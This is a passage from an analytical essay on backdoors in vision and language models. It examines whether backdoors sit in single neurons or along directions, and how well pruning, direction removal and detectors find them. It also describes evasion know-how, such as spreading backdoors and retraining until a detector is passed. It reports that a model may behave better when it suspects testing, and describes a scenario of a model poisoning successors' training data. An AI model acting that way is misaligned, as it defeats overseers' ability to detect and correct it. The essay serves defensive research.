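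If a defender cancels the shift in 5% of the neurons, the shift along the direction only falls from 8 to 7.6. If the payload needs a shift of at least 5, the defender has to cancel the shift in 1,537 neurons to block it, and pruning that many would also remove whatever they contribute to the normal task. But the defender can instead project out the direction by subtracting the activations' component along it. This removes the whole shift of 8 and leaves the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to the direction unchanged.

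A backdoor that lies along a single direction in activation space, spread across many neurons, isn't localized in particular neurons, but a defender who knows the direction can remove it in one step. A pruning experiment can't distinguish it from a backdoor with no simple structure.

### When a single neuron is a natural choice

We could describe the same layer using 4,096 rotated axes, one of which points along the trigger's direction. The backdoor would then occupy a single coordinate. Whether neurons deserve more attention than any other set of axes depends on how the network uses the neurons.

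Neurons are a natural unit to study after a non-linear function, because the function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and −3, and the network replaces negative values with zero. The result is 3 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying the function, the same point has coordinates of 0 and about 4.2. The function then changes nothing, and rotating back gives 3 and −3. Since the choice of axes affects the result, a network can use a single neuron as a detector that stays at zero until a feature appears. ResNet18's channels pass through a function of this kind, which may be one reason pruning so often works on them. However, a network can also use several neurons together to detect one feature.

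The residual stream of a transformer is different. Attention heads and blocks of neurons read the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and write to it by adding the output of another matrix. Let $Q$ be any rotation. If we rotate the stream from $x$ to $Qx$, we can multiply every writing matrix by $Q$ and replace every reading matrix $W$ with $WQ^\top$. Each component then receives

$$WQ^\top Qx = Wx,$$

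exactly as before. The model's answers stay the same, but every individual coordinate of the stream now means something else.

Normalization in some transformers subtracts the average of the coordinates before each layer uses them, which would erase a shift that is equal in every coordinate. A trigger in such a model could instead raise half of the coordinates by 0.125 and lower the other half by the same amount, and the rest of the example would still hold.

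*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) similarly criticizes methods that search for a set of backdoor neurons as less principled for transformers, whose features don't necessarily line up with the coordinates of the residual stream. A large model can also learn more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal.

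### Estimating a direction from a difference of means

A researcher who knows the trigger can estimate its direction by averaging. For $N$ clean inputs $x_j$ and the same inputs with the trigger added, $x'_j$, the estimate is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(a(x'_j) - a(x_j)\big),$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer. TAC averages the size of each channel's change, whereas this calculation keeps the sign and treats all the changes together as one vector. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction of length 1.

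The average can reveal a direction even when single neurons are too noisy to interpret. Suppose that in the 4,096-neuron example, the change in each neuron varies from input to input with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 pairs of inputs, the average change in each neuron is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.1, so we can't tell which neurons respond. But the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the true one. With 1,000 pairs, the similarity is about 0.97.

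To test whether a behaviour depends on a direction, researchers can remove that direction at every layer and compare the result with removing a random one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes such a test on language-model behaviour that didn't come from backdoors. Removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. Removing the difference-of-means direction eliminated most of the behaviour.

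The same study shows that quite different directions can separate the same two groups of inputs, so a direction that separates them isn't necessarily the one the model uses. A direction fitted by regression separated test examples about as well as the difference of means did. But when the researchers estimated each direction separately on the two halves of the data, the two regression directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the two differences of means.

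### Removing the direction from vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues applied this approach to backdoored vision transformers. These models cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token gathers information from the others, and its final activations determine the label. The team used published models from BackdoorBench, trained on data that was 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned.

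They estimated a direction at each layer and chose the layer where adding or subtracting it became much more effective than in the layer before. They then removed that direction $r$, scaled to length 1, from the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W.$$

They did this to the initial embedding and to the output matrices of every attention layer and neuron block, so none of them could still write along the direction. The table shows average results for models whose backdoors originally succeeded at least 90% of the time.

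| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

After the removal, the models labeled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. This is lower than clean accuracy, but the trigger also distorts the image, which may account for some of the gap.

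The exception was the Blend attack on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The Blend trigger is a picture mixed into the whole image, so each patch contains a different part of the picture, and the early layers have to detect a different feature in each. This could explain why one direction wasn't enough. But the team reports no such failure for Blend on CIFAR-10, so the explanation is incomplete.

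The results are strong evidence that the direction was necessary for these models' backdoors but not for their normal task. The evidence that it was sufficient is less clear. Adding the estimated change to clean images at one layer, with a separate vector for every token, produced the attacker's label 93.7% of the time. Changing only the extra token produced it 67.6% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't show that the backdoors were spread over many neurons. A direction of length 1 could put almost all its weight on one coordinate. One way to check is to calculate

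$$\frac{1}{\sum_i d_i^4},$$

where $d_i$ is the weight on coordinate $i$. The result is 1 if a single coordinate has all the weight, and 4,096 if 4,096 coordinates share it equally. Karayalçin and colleagues don't report a measure of this kind or compare the repair with removing the best set of heads or neurons.

The choice of attacks also limits the conclusion. All the attacks tested changed the labels of the poisoned images and used one target label, so the tests didn't include Narcissus or Grond, which were among the hardest backdoors to prune from convolutional networks. Grond's training method suppresses conspicuous channels, but that wouldn't by itself prevent many weak channels from sharing a direction.

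### A direction that overlaps with refusal

A direction, like a neuron, can be involved in normal behaviour as well as a backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted backdoors in language models and estimated a direction from the models' responses to triggered and ordinary prompts. They found that this direction captured most of the backdoor but overlapped with several directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing it also made one Qwen model comply with harmful requests more often.

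Their repair removes the backdoor direction while preserving four refusal directions. If $b$ is the backdoor direction and the columns of $R$ are the refusal directions, the repair uses

$$u = (I - RR^\top)b, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Here $u$ is the component of $b$ orthogonal to all the refusal directions. The new matrix's output has no component along $b$, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

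Suppose there is one refusal direction, and $b$ has components of 0.6 along it and 0.8 along a second direction. A component of the network writes 5 along the refusal direction and nothing along the second, so its output along $b$ is 0.6 × 5 = 3. Projecting out $b$ in the ordinary way reduces the output along the refusal direction from 5 to 3.2. The new repair keeps it at 5 and adds −3.75 along the second direction, so the output along $b$ becomes 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0.

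The repair has to make a larger change when $b$ overlaps more with the refusal directions. If $b$ had 0.95 of its length along the refusal direction, the same repair would have to write about −15 along the other direction. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and the repair would be impossible.

Kim and colleagues report the lowest average attack success among the defences they compared, including 0% for code injection attacks. However, they estimate a separate backdoor direction for each of layers 12 to 34, so "a single direction" means one per layer. They also average activations over the model's responses, so their direction may partly represent the model writing the payload rather than detecting the trigger. This could contribute to the overlap with refusal.

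### Other triggers that reach the same region

If a backdoor is a region of activation space, a different input might also reach it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They estimated the difference-of-means direction from the 512 features that enter the final layer. For a patch backdoor, moving clean features along this direction 60% of the way to the triggered features raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to about 90%. Moving them the whole way raised it to almost 100%.

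They then searched for small changes to an image that would produce both the attacker's label and a shift along the direction. The search increases

$$-L(f(x), y_t) + \beta\, \varphi(x)^\top d,$$

where $L$ is the classification error for the attacker's label $y_t$, $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features, $d$ is the backdoor direction and $\beta$ controls how much the direction matters. Each result is an "alternative trigger". Unlike a patch that works on many images, it is made for one particular image.

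These changes often worked on networks that had apparently been repaired. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after repair by either of two methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains it to match some internal activity of a clean network. A success rate of about 10% is no better than chance.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
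|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| IAD | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Knowing the original trigger wasn't enough to remove the backdoor either. Abad and colleagues retrained networks on correctly labeled images that contained the trigger. For every attack except IAD, the original trigger's success rate fell close to chance, but alternative triggers often still worked. A defender who tests only the original trigger can therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

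The evidence that the alternative triggers use the backdoor is weaker. Small, calculated changes to an image can make even a clean network produce a chosen label. On CIFAR-10, a standard search that ignored the backdoor direction produced the attacker's label at least 97% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, while changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers fail on clean networks, but they don't report running the alternative-trigger search on those networks, so we can't tell how much of the success in the table comes from the backdoor.

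The shift along the direction doesn't settle the question, because it is measured just before the final layer. At that point, anything that makes the network predict the target class has to move the features towards that class, with or without a backdoor.

Karayalçin and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at the middle layers. They changed clean images to cause any misclassification, then compared the resulting shift in activations with the trigger's direction. In the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, some of the changed images happened to receive the attacker's label. For these images, the average cosine similarity at the sixth layer was 0.68 for WaNet and 0.80 for Bpp, compared with −0.13 and 0.23 for images that received other labels. For the BadNets patch, the corresponding averages were 0.05 and 0.06. So small changes can shift activations in the same direction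 as a faint trigger, but in the patch model, those that produced the attacker's label mostly seemed to shift them in other directions.

In language models, different words can sometimes activate the same backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the triggers used to plant the backdoors also produced the payload. In Souly and colleagues' models, by contrast, phrases that resembled the triggers mostly didn't activate the backdoors. The number of inputs that can activate a backdoor evidently depends on how the model learned it.

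### Directions that detect and directions that control

Antoun and colleagues found that a direction can identify triggered inputs perfectly and still be useless for removing the backdoor. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the blocks of neurons, and the residual stream, then looked for directions that were active at the end of a trigger but not in ordinary text or translation requests.

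Each direction's F1 score combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, so a score of 1 means it makes no mistakes. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three kinds of activation contained a direction with an F1 of 1 for the French trigger. But adding directions from the attention heads or the block of neurons made at most 2% of ordinary prompts continue in French, while adding directions from the residual stream made 89% do so. Removing selected residual-stream directions reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by 79 percentage points.

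These are the best results from a search over many autoencoder settings, and the detection and control scores can come from different autoencoders. Two individual runs show the same contrast:

| Activations | Directions in the dictionary | Best F1 | French on ordinary prompts after adding a direction | Effect of removing selected directions from triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1% | No fall in French |
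| Residual stream | 32,768 | 0.999 | 89% | French fell from 82% to 3% |

One possible reason is that each layer's attention heads or neurons add only part of the trigger's signal to the residual stream. Suppose 20 components each add 0.4 along the trigger's direction, for a total of 8. If a component's output otherwise varies by only 0.05, a defender can detect the trigger almost perfectly from that component alone. But removing its contribution leaves 7.6, which is still enough to produce the payload. A defender can remove the full 8 from the residual stream.

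The results also depend on the layer. In the residual stream after layer 31, the best direction for French caught 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its detections were correct. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected directions didn't reduce French continuations, which went from 71% to 77%, and adding them produced French at most 3% of the time. By this layer, the directions seem to reflect whether the model will write French but no longer control it.

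Antoun and colleagues found directions that responded to both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the 10 they could compare in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model may therefore have learned a partly shared way of detecting the two Latin trigger phrases. If so, removing a shared direction could weaken both backdoors, but removing a direction specific to one trigger would leave the other backdoor intact.

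### A backdoor that survives the loss of one direction

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, describes a backdoor that is harder to disable by removing a single direction than those in the vision transformers. The main experiments use COCONUT, which trains a language model to reason without writing out its steps. Instead of producing a word, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input. The model Parekh attacked is based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and takes three such steps before answering.

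The trigger is the token "cf". The attacker trains a new vector to represent this token, along with the rest of the model, and stores the vector in the model's embedding table. On a dataset of true-or-false logic questions, the trigger flips the model's answer. Parekh tried to remove this backdoor in several ways:

| What Parekh removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99–99.5% |
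| The attention head with the largest effect | 97% | 98% |
| Ten of the 144 attention heads | 63% | 70% |
| 5% of the neurons | 98.5% | 99% |
| 20% of the neurons | 90% | 90.5% |
| 30% of the neurons | 47% | 60.5% |
| One estimated backdoor direction | 100% | 99.5% |

No single head had an effect above 0.03, or three percentage points. Parekh compares this with an effect of 0.90 for an ordinary language-model backdoor, citing *Backdoor Attribution*. But 0.90 appears to be that paper's main result for removing about 3% of the heads together, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The neuron results come from Fine-Pruning, which often misses small sets of neurons that a better search can find. The head results are stronger evidence that the backdoor is both spread and entangled, although another combination of heads might still work better.

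But a linear probe, which measures activations along one fitted direction, perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs after the first reasoning step, even when only 1% of the training data contained the trigger. Parekh then removed an estimated backdoor direction from the reasoning vectors. Attack success stayed at 100%, even when the estimate used correct labels for which inputs contained the trigger.

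Parekh's explanation is that training pulls triggered activations into a tight cluster and distributes the signal over many directions. The payload suggests another explanation, because the trigger has to turn "true" into "false" and "false" into "true". If it adds 8 along some direction for true statements and subtracts 8 for false ones, the average change is zero, and a difference of means misses it. Any signal that only marks the trigger's presence would still appear in the average, and that is enough for a probe. The vision transformers always had to produce the same label, so their changes didn't cancel in this way.

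The repair may also have failed because removing a direction from the reasoning vectors leaves the trigger token in the prompt, where later steps may still be able to attend to it. Karayalçin and colleagues intervened more thoroughly, removing their direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Parekh's result therefore shows that removing one estimated direction can fail even when detection is perfect, but it doesn't prove that no single direction would work.

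Parekh also argues that the harmful information lies in the sequence of reasoning vectors and not in any one of them. On a different set of questions, with several possible answers, each vector alone favoured the correct answer, although the model's final answer was wrong. This is consistent with the probe's success, because a single vector can show that the trigger was present without showing which wrong answer the model will give.

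This backdoor can look localized in the embedding table even though it looks spread out in the rest of the model. The trigger enters through a single altered row of the table, which Parekh suggests a defender could find by comparing the table with a trusted copy. Restoring the original row might disable the backdoor, but the attacker also trained the rest of the model, and Parekh doesn't report trying this repair.

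### Finding a direction without the trigger

Most of these methods require knowing the trigger in advance. The difference of means and the probe both need triggered inputs, and Antoun and colleagues also used triggered prompts to choose among their autoencoders' directions. The methods can show how a known backdoor works, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually has no triggered inputs to compare with the clean ones.

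Searching blindly for a direction is harder than searching for a neuron. In the 4,096-neuron example, a defender could test every neuron but not every direction, because there are infinitely many. The shift along a random direction would typically be only $8/\sqrt{4096} = 0.125$, no larger than the shift in a single neuron. A defender who had the right direction could easily remove a spread backdoor, but knowing that such a direction exists hardly helps the defender find it.

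Parekh tested some detectors that don't use the trigger on a larger model with 3 billion parameters. It reports their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. A method based on distance from the centre of the data scored 0.001, and one based on clustering scored 0.086. Both almost always ranked clean inputs above triggered ones, so reversing their rankings would have separated the two well, although Parekh counts both as failures. A defender who doesn't know which inputs are triggered would need some other reason to reverse the rankings, and the tight clustering that Parekh describes might provide one.

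Antoun and colleagues tried to imitate a blind inspection by training autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, these autoencoders still contained directions that made the model continue ordinary prompts in French 91% of the time and in German 93%. The German result weakens their suggestion that the model knew too little German for one direction to make it switch languages.

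But these autoencoders represented the backdoors poorly. When they rewrote the model's activations with no directions removed, the triggers produced French only 16% of the time and German not at all. The researchers therefore couldn't test whether removing the directions would disable the backdoors. In layer 26, where the rewriting preserved the backdoors better, removing directions reduced the rate of French responses from 75% to 39% and of German responses from 92% to 39%. The researchers still needed the triggers to choose the directions and measure the result.

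Karayalçin and colleagues propose a check for vision transformers that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The final layer has a direction for each label, and activations along that direction raise the label's score. The check measures how closely the output weights of the early layers align with each direction. If the alignment is unusually strong for one label, the early layers may contain a shortcut to it.

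This check easily detected WaNet and Bpp, gave borderline results for another faint trigger, and failed on patch triggers. A patch trigger has to pass through more layers before it reaches the token that determines the label, so it may leave no direct shortcut in the early weights. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker with full control of training could evade the check fairly easily.

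## What an inspection that finds no backdoor can show

Someone who inspects an unfamiliar model and finds nothing suspicious would like to conclude that it has no backdoor. If the inspection looks for a few units or a direction that carries the backdoor, the argument goes like this:

1. If the model had a hidden conditional behaviour, it would contain a compact internal trace of it.
2. If the model contained such a trace, the inspection would find it.
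3. The inspection found no such trace.
4. Therefore, the model has no hidden conditional behaviour.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt at least one of them.

### Whether every hidden behaviour leaves a compact trace

Copying a neuron 1,200 times produces a backdoor that can't be removed by deleting a few units, and Grond survives pruning in practice. So the first premise is false if a trace must consist of a few units. A defender of the argument can reply that activations on triggered and clean inputs must still differ somewhere, so the trace could be a direction in activation space.

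The TrojAI programme's final report gives some evidence for this reply. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models with planted trigger phrases. For each trigger, the researchers fitted a linear probe in every layer and kept the best result. The average AUC was 0.935, and most probes stopped improving after the fourth layer.

The probes did better when the payload came immediately after the trigger in the training examples (average AUC 0.998) than when it came at a random place later in the text (0.865). The labels may explain part of this gap, because an input counted as triggered only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, which is harder to predict if the payload can start anywhere. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the share of poisoned examples had little effect on the probes.

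However, fitting these probes required the trigger. Counting any direction as a trace makes the first premise more plausible but the second less plausible, because the inspector has to find the right direction without the trigger.

The behaviour may also come from outside the network. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists other places where an attacker can hide a conditional instruction for an AI agent, including its stored memory, a plugin or a tool description. An agent with a clean network and a poisoned memory can act as if it had a backdoor. Testing a model in a chat window can't certify it for use in a different harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and memory. Inspectors can limit their conclusion to behaviour stored in the weights, but this makes it less useful to someone who wants to know whether the whole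 agent is safe.

### Whether the inspection would find the trace

The best argument for the second premise is that detectors have often worked. One TrojAI team treated a model's weights as a long list of numbers, picked out those that best separated known clean models from known backdoored ones, and trained a simple classifier on them. Reese and colleagues report the classifier's AUC for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones in six rounds of the programme's competition, and it was at least 0.96 in four of them.

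But the same classifier scored 0.96 in an object-detection round in August 2022 and 0.52, barely better than chance, in another six months later. Another team's method scored 0.93 in the later round, so the backdoors were detectable. Weight analysis also became less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out statistically.

The classifier also needed many labelled models to learn from. Hughes and colleagues argue that someone auditing a language model often has much less to work with. A third party inspecting a downloaded model usually has neither the training data nor a trusted clean version to compare it with. Even an employee of the company that trained the model might find that the attacker has deleted the poisoned data. The auditor does have the weights and an idea of which behaviours would be worrying.

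An inspection can also fail to isolate a backdoor when the inspectors have the trigger. Another TrojAI team compared a clean question-answering model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 directions on the output of the neuron block in each of the 12 layers, then checked which directions were active in texts with and without the trigger. In several layers of the backdoored model, the two sets of active directions overlapped less than in the clean model. But the overlap also fell when they compared texts that didn't contain the trigger, so they couldn't attribute the difference to the backdoor.

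The team studied only one pair of models and looked only at directions active on neutral words such as years and city names, so it would have missed a direction active only on the trigger. Antoun and colleagues later used autoencoders to find directions that identified triggers perfectly in a different language model. Together, the results suggest that an inspector who finds nothing with an autoencoder may have used the wrong autoencoder or looked in the wrong place.

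The second premise also has a theoretical limit. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that in a restricted class of networks, a trainer can plant backdoors that no inspection of the weights can reliably detect.

### What counts as finding nothing

In the third premise, "found nothing" usually means that no score exceeded some threshold. Clean networks contain natural trojans, which can trigger false alarms, and Reese and colleagues say that false alarms remained a challenge throughout the programme. An inspector can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or dismissing the weaker ones, but either choice can hide a real backdoor.

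A more careful inspector would set the threshold in advance, using networks known to be clean. This is practical for small image classifiers, which researchers can train by the hundred. It's much harder for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because nobody can afford to train hundreds of clean copies.

### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Since none of the premises is certain, it makes more sense to ask how much a clean result should change the inspector's mind. Let $p$ be the probability of a backdoor before the inspection and $s$ the method's sensitivity, the share of backdoors it catches. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

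$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the method catches 95% of concentrated backdoors but only 10% of spread ones. These numbers are invented to show how much the results depend on the kind of backdoor. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 models.

| Kind of backdoor | Caught | Missed | Models with a clean result | Risk after a clean result |
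|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concentrated | 950 | 50 | 99,050 | 0.05% |
| 900 concentrated, 100 spread | 865 | 135 | 99,135 | 0.14% |
| All spread | 100 | 900 | 99,900 | 0.90% |

A clean result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.05% if all the backdoors are concentrated, but only to about 0.9% if they are all spread. In the middle row, spread backdoors are a tenth of the total but two thirds of those that the method misses (90 of 135).

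A second method helps less if it looks for the same kind of trace as the first. Suppose that it also catches 95% of concentrated backdoors and 10% of spread ones, and that within each group its misses are unrelated to those of the first method. In the mixed case, about 83 backdoors get past both methods, 81 of them spread. If the second method instead caught 86.5% of each kind, which is the same overall share, only about 18 would get past both. This may be why Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

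To justify a detection rate like 95%, someone has to test the method on known backdoors. Catching 59 out of 59 would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the method catches at least 95% of backdoors of that kind. But this holds only if the test backdoors are a random sample of the ones the inspector might meet.

### Why test results may not carry over to real attackers

It is hard to defend the assumption that an inspection detects real attackers' backdoors as reliably as it detects test backdoors. Researchers plant the test backdoors themselves, usually with standard methods, and a real attacker may choose a different method because the standard ones are easy to detect. The measured sensitivity describes the backdoors that researchers chose to test, and testing more of the same kind doesn't show how well the inspection detects other kinds.

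TrojAI's rules also filtered out weak backdoors. In one language-model round, organisers accepted a poisoned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams all had a perfect AUC of 1. When the organisers ran these detectors on 12 models that included backdoors too weak for the competition, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Weak backdoors weren't always harder to find, though. In an earlier question-answering round, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

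An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may need only a weak backdoor. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

The detectors were also often specialised for a particular round. In three early image-classification rounds, one team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models as the competition went on. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the characteristics of the trigger. An attacker who controls training can choose all three.

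Some evidence suggests that an inspection can detect backdoors even when their trigger is new to it. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size, so that the arbitrary order of the neurons no longer mattered. A classifier trained on these sorted weights reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the test networks had a different trigger from the training networks. But both triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, were ordinary image patterns, and neither came from an attacker trying to defeat the classifier.

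An attacker who can run the detector can also train backdoored models repeatedly and release one that passes. If the detector has a 95% chance of catching each model, independently of the others, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it in 20 training runs. The detector would then catch far fewer than 95% of the backdoored models released this way, even though nobody has changed the detector or invented a better attack.

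The attacker can also make the backdoor apply to fewer inputs. One of the TrojAI teams treated the normal task and the backdoor task as two probability distributions and argued that the distance between them determines how detectable the backdoor is. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. In a simple case of their theorem, the trigger works on a share $q$ of inputs, the backdoor task contains those inputs equally often with and without the trigger, and ordinary data almost never contain it. The distance is then at most

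$$\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

For a trigger that works on every input, the limit is 0.5. If it works on only one input in 10,000, for example only on requests about a particular piece of software, the limit is about 0.0001. The theorem compares the two tasks and doesn't cover how many neurons the backdoor uses, so a very selective backdoor could still leave a conspicuous neuron. But the theorem is a reason to doubt that results for triggers that work on any input apply to very selective ones.

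The programme's results are limited evidence about frontier models because it did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. Many of the early rounds also used simple attacks, and the backdoors in the language-model round described above had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. These limits explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores on some language models but still call the security of large language models an unsolved problem.

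Researchers who audit language models for hidden goals and biases face the same selection problem. They usually test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to find the planted bias in 163 such models. Without access to the models' internals, the agent tended to succeed more with models that readily revealed their bias in words (a rank correlation of 0.79). A high success rate may therefore mean that the test models readily revealed their biases.

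*AuditBench* (2026) similarly argues that models which freely confess are trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment. It cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered the objective that researchers had trained a model to conceal. So audits can find flaws that a model has learned to hide, but this exercise tested only one model and one objective. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it's unclear whether they transfer to behaviours that nobody planted.

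### Three ways a frontier model could get a hidden behaviour

How much an inspector should rely on the evidence about localization depends on where the hidden behaviour might have come from.

The pruning experiments are most relevant to an outside attacker who can only plant documents on the web, because ordinary poisoning usually produced backdoors that pruning could remove. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce Grond's resistance to pruning by changing only the data, but failed. An outsider also can't test the finished model against the developer's inspection before release, although they could practise on a smaller model. The developer normally still has the training data and can search it.

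Even so, the first premise isn't secure. Narcissus needs only poisoned data and survived most attempts at pruning. Removing attention heads had very uneven effects on the language-model backdoors that Yu and colleagues tested. The image experiments also used far higher poisoning rates than Souly and colleagues needed for language models. A clean result is evidence against this kind of attack, but nobody has measured how strong it is for a frontier model.

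**An insider who controls training** can change the training procedure, run the company's own detectors and delete the evidence. The relevant experiments are those in which attackers deliberately hid or spread a backdoor, such as Grond and the attacks by Tan and Shokri. This insider's backdoor probably belongs in the bottom row of the table above, where a clean result makes almost no difference.

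However, most of those experiments used image classifiers with far fewer parameters than a frontier model. Hughes and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to make language-model backdoors harder for activation monitors to detect. An insider would also have to hide the changed training code and extra training runs from coworkers. So an attacker with full control can defeat several kinds of inspection in small networks, but we don't know how difficult this would be in a frontier model.

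The insider could be an AI system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a scenario in which a model poisons the training data of future models. If the model could change only the data, its backdoor might be as concentrated as an outsider's. If it could also change the training code, it could try the same methods as a human insider.

A model can also learn to behave differently in certain situations without anyone intending it. Upstox, a financial news site, reports that according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was. Someone who wants to rule out hidden conditional behaviour should care about this as much as about a backdoor, even though it isn't one in the strict sense.

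The evidence about localization is least informative about backdoors that nobody planted. In the pruning experiments, researchers chose a simple trigger that almost perfectly predicted the payload. A model could base the judgement "this looks like a test" on many features of a prompt, all of which it also uses for other purposes. On the other hand, no attacker has chosen the model that best evades inspection. The deer-antler patterns that the ABS scanner found in clean networks show that some unplanned weaknesses involve a single powerful neuron. But Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans in language models as generally harder to detect than planted ones.

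### What Anthropic's 2026 reports claim

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several assessments of hidden or harmful behaviour in 2026. In its February risk report, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" and said it doesn't believe Claude Opus 4.6 has dangerous coherent goals that would raise this risk.

The report uses "coherent" for goals that could motivate the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. A backdoor can stay inactive until a rare trigger appears, so a model could have no dangerous coherent goals and still have a backdoor. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the Indian news outlet NDTV quoted in February, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

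Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has a limited role in this assessment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 organises much of its evidence around claims about what to expect from the training process, what the alignment tests found, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The February risk report places "exploratory interpretability investigations" under the last of these, along with model organism exercises and tests of the model's ability to carry out sabotage. According to the passage quoted by Upstox, Anthropic also relied on interpretability tools, improved tests and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments to conclude that the model's awareness of being tested wasn't hiding important problems.

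This relies less on interpretability than the argument at the start of this section does. The interpretability tools help check whether the behavioural tests are misleading, and the conclusion doesn't depend on finding every possible trigger inside the model. The tests and the tools could still miss the same backdoor if neither ever involves the trigger.

Later assessments also covered how the model was made. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring the training data and on attempts to defeat the monitoring of reinforcement learning. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on whether a backdoor is localized, although an insider might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

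Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reported "no new concerning alignment properties" and said the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

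Anthropic has also tested its audit on models with known problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The person and the agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but doesn't establish a high detection rate. Even if the three were a random sample of all possible saboteurs, an audit that catches only 37% of them would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Anthropic also hadn't trained these models to conceal their behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. A model with a backdoor might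 behave normally throughout such an audit unless the auditors happened to use the trigger.

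## Evidence that does not depend on finding a small set of units

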